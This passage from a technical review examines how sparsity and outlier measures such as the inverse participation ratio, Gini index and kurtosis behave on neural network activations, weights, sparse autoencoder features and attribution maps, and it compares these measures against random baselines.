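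*From Attention to Activation* reports that kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 with a version of Adam that transforms gradients with orthogonal matrices. The paper also changed the attention formula, so we can't attribute the drop to the optimiser alone. Two papers from 2026 found smaller and less consistent effects. In the distilled models of *Advancing Model Refinement*, Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on the other two. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* found lighter tails in a model with linear attention, which takes less compute, than in one with standard attention, though activation kurtosis fluctuated about as much in both.

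Most of this research aims to make activations easier to quantise, meaning to store with only a few bits each. The quantisation scale must cover the largest value, so one huge coordinate leaves few distinct levels for the rest. With 4-bit storage, the outlier-free model of Park and colleagues averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for the version trained with Adam.

### Large coordinates need not mean anything

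A single outlier is enough to give a high IPR. The table compares three vectors, each with 1,280 coordinates. The second is Gaussian noise with one coordinate set to 20 times the noise's standard deviation.

| Vector | IPR | 1,280 × IPR | Gini index of amplitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.0023 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian noise with one outlier | 0.058 | 74 | 0.42 |
| 128 equal entries, the rest zero | 0.0078 | 10 | 0.90 |

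Adding the outlier multiplies the IPR by 25, although the outlier has only 24 per cent of the power. The Gini index hardly changes, because the other 1,279 coordinates are still noise. The third vector, in which nine out of ten coordinates are zero, is much closer to what most people mean by a sparse code, but its IPR is far lower than that of the noise with an outlier.

The outlier might also have the same value for every token. It would then raise the kurtosis of every activation vector without distinguishing between tokens. Subtracting each coordinate's average over tokens before scoring would expose this case. The kurtosis test subtracts only the average over one token's coordinates, so it doesn't expose it.

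Training experiments also suggest that the outliers themselves have little function, since Park and colleagues removed them with no loss of accuracy at full precision. *S2D* (2026) describes the dominant directions in a model as meaningful but their extreme magnitudes as mostly artefacts of optimisation.

Testing whether individual coordinates are meaningful requires a different method. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 627 sentences through 12 language models and matched each coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of another. On held-out sentences, the correlation between matched coordinates averaged 0.27 in the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 comparisons. Rotation also lowered the match with brain scans of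 people reading the same sentences, by 17 per cent in one experiment and 27 per cent in another.

The models' own coordinates still scored well below the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find, so they call the axes "partially canonical". Their score measures whether coordinates recur across systems, which neither the IPR nor the Gini index does. Outliers could still contribute to the gap between the original axes and randomly rotated ones. A random rotation mixes every large coordinate into all the new axes. Unless the analyst first puts the coordinates on a common scale, this makes the new axes more alike and leaves fewer distinct patterns to match.

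### Sparsity across neurons and across inputs

Activations form a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Scoring a row measures how few neurons respond to one input, and scoring a column measures how few inputs activate one neuron. Neuroscientists call these population sparseness and lifetime sparseness. Three patterns of four inputs and four neurons show that the two can differ completely. Every active entry is 1, and the average scores exclude rows and columns that are all zeros.

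| Pattern | Average IPR across neurons | Average IPR across inputs | Gini index of all 16 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron fires for every input | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Each input has its own neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All neurons fire for one input only | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

An outlier coordinate that is always large resembles the first pattern. A neuron that detects a rare feature has a high score when the measure is computed across inputs, regardless of the other neurons' activations. Computing a single Gini index over all the entries stacked into one vector does not distinguish these cases.

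He, Noci and colleagues instead take each neuron's root-mean-square activation over all inputs and compute the kurtosis of these values without subtracting their mean. This kurtosis equals the number of neurons times the IPR of the values. It is 4, the maximum, for the first pattern and 1, the minimum, for the other two, so it detects neurons whose activations are large on average and misses those that fire strongly but rarely.

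In a randomly rotated basis with many coordinates, the expected kurtosis in this test is about 1 + 2/D, where D is the participation ratio of the activations' principal directions, computed without subtracting the mean. This chance baseline is close to 1 if the activations spread over many dimensions, and rises to about 3 if every input produces nearly the same vector, because D is then close to 1. A kurtosis of 2.5 could therefore indicate a privileged basis in this test, but would be unremarkable in the test of Elhage and colleagues, where the baseline is 3.

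He, Noci and colleagues found that kurtosis and similarity between inputs rise together in trained models. In the layer with the most extreme outliers, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and the average correlation between inputs peaked above 0.8. The baseline explains at most a rise in kurtosis from 1 to 3, so nearly all of that kurtosis depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Sparse activations in reinforcement learning

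*Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* studies agents that learn to control simulated robots from rewards. It adds a layer that splits a vector into L groups of V entries and applies a softmax to each group. The softmax takes the exponential of each entry and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its group, so the entries in each group are positive and add up to 1.

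The paper stacks the absolute values of all the activations into one vector and computes its Gini index with a formula equivalent to Hurley and Rickard's. On two humanoid tasks, the Gini index of the new layer rose during training, and higher values were associated with higher total reward.

This association is weak evidence that sparsity improves learning. Both quantities change during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The layer also produces sparsity by construction. For a large group whose inputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the softmax gives a Gini index of about 0.52 before the agent has learned anything. Doubling the inputs, which is equivalent to halving the softmax temperature, raises the index to about 0.84.

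Adding the layer also keeps the activations bounded and increases the number of dimensions they occupy, and either effect could account for better returns. An experiment to isolate the effect of the Gini index would have to vary it while holding both fixed.

Other results in the same paper are evidence against a simple link between sparsity and performance. For groups of size V, the layer's Gini index is at most 1 − 1/V, reached when each group has a single active entry. The limit for groups of four is therefore 0.75, and larger groups have a higher limit. But with 64 groups, agents performed about equally well at every group size, and groups of four were sometimes slightly better. Two other methods of forcing discrete codes gave lower returns than the softmax layer, though this may be because they use a biased gradient estimate.

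The stacked index also doesn't show whether the layer prevents collapse, as intended. In collapse, different inputs produce nearly the same activations. An agent whose groups always selected the same entries would have the maximum Gini index even though it had collapsed completely. The paper checks for collapse separately, with a measure of dimension.

### Singular vectors and learned features

A weight matrix can also be split into pairs of singular vectors, with one vector of each pair in the matrix's input space and the other in its output space. The matrix maps each input vector to its paired output vector, multiplied by a number called the singular value. The IPR of a singular vector measures how many coordinates contribute to it. Few published results for language models both state the basis and include a random baseline, so there is little to compare with the Fourier results for modular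 addition.

The singular vectors of a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers are random directions, so their average IPR, used as the baseline, is 3/(N + 2), where N is the number of coordinates in the vector. For a matrix that connects 768 residual coordinates to 3,072 neurons, the baseline is 0.0039 on the residual side and 0.0010 on the neuron side. The IPR also has a different meaning on each side, because only the neuron side has a nonlinear function that singles out its coordinates.

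A high IPR on the residual side could simply reflect an outlier. If a 768 × 768 matrix contains random numbers, but one row is ten times larger than the others, its leading singular vector on the output side has an IPR of about 0.98 even though the matrix contains no learned structure. Scores can also be unstable when singular values are nearly equal, because a tiny change to the matrix can rotate the corresponding singular vectors into one another.

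Instead of using the coordinates in which activations are stored, a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to express each activation vector as a combination of only a few of them. A high Gini index or IPR for the coefficients is therefore partly a product of the training objective, as with any basis found by search. The same applies to *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), which rotates neuron weights using an objective that includes kurtosis. A fair baseline would run the same training on random activations with the same covariance as the real ones.

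The dictionary usually has more directions than the space has dimensions, so it is not strictly a basis. A vector can have many sets of coefficients, and the squared coefficients need not add up to the vector's power. It would be cleaner to compute the IPR of each learned direction in the original coordinates, where the training objective does not directly reward concentration. An IPR well above 3/(N + 2) would show that the feature relies on a few coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features align with outlier coordinates, but give no figures.

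### Attribution maps

Researchers also apply the Gini index to attribution maps, which assign each input feature, such as a pixel, a share of the network's output. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) used it to measure how sparse these maps are. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the training inputs. Adversarial training gave sparser maps for image classifiers, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data.

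An attribution map describes how one output of a network depends on one input, and is not a representation inside the network. In a one-layer model, sparse weights lead directly to sparse attributions, but the link is weaker in deep networks. When Chalasani and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the weights in convolutional networks, the resulting maps were much less sparse than those from adversarial training at comparable accuracy. A high Gini index for an attribution map is therefore not evidence that a deep network's weights or activations are localised.
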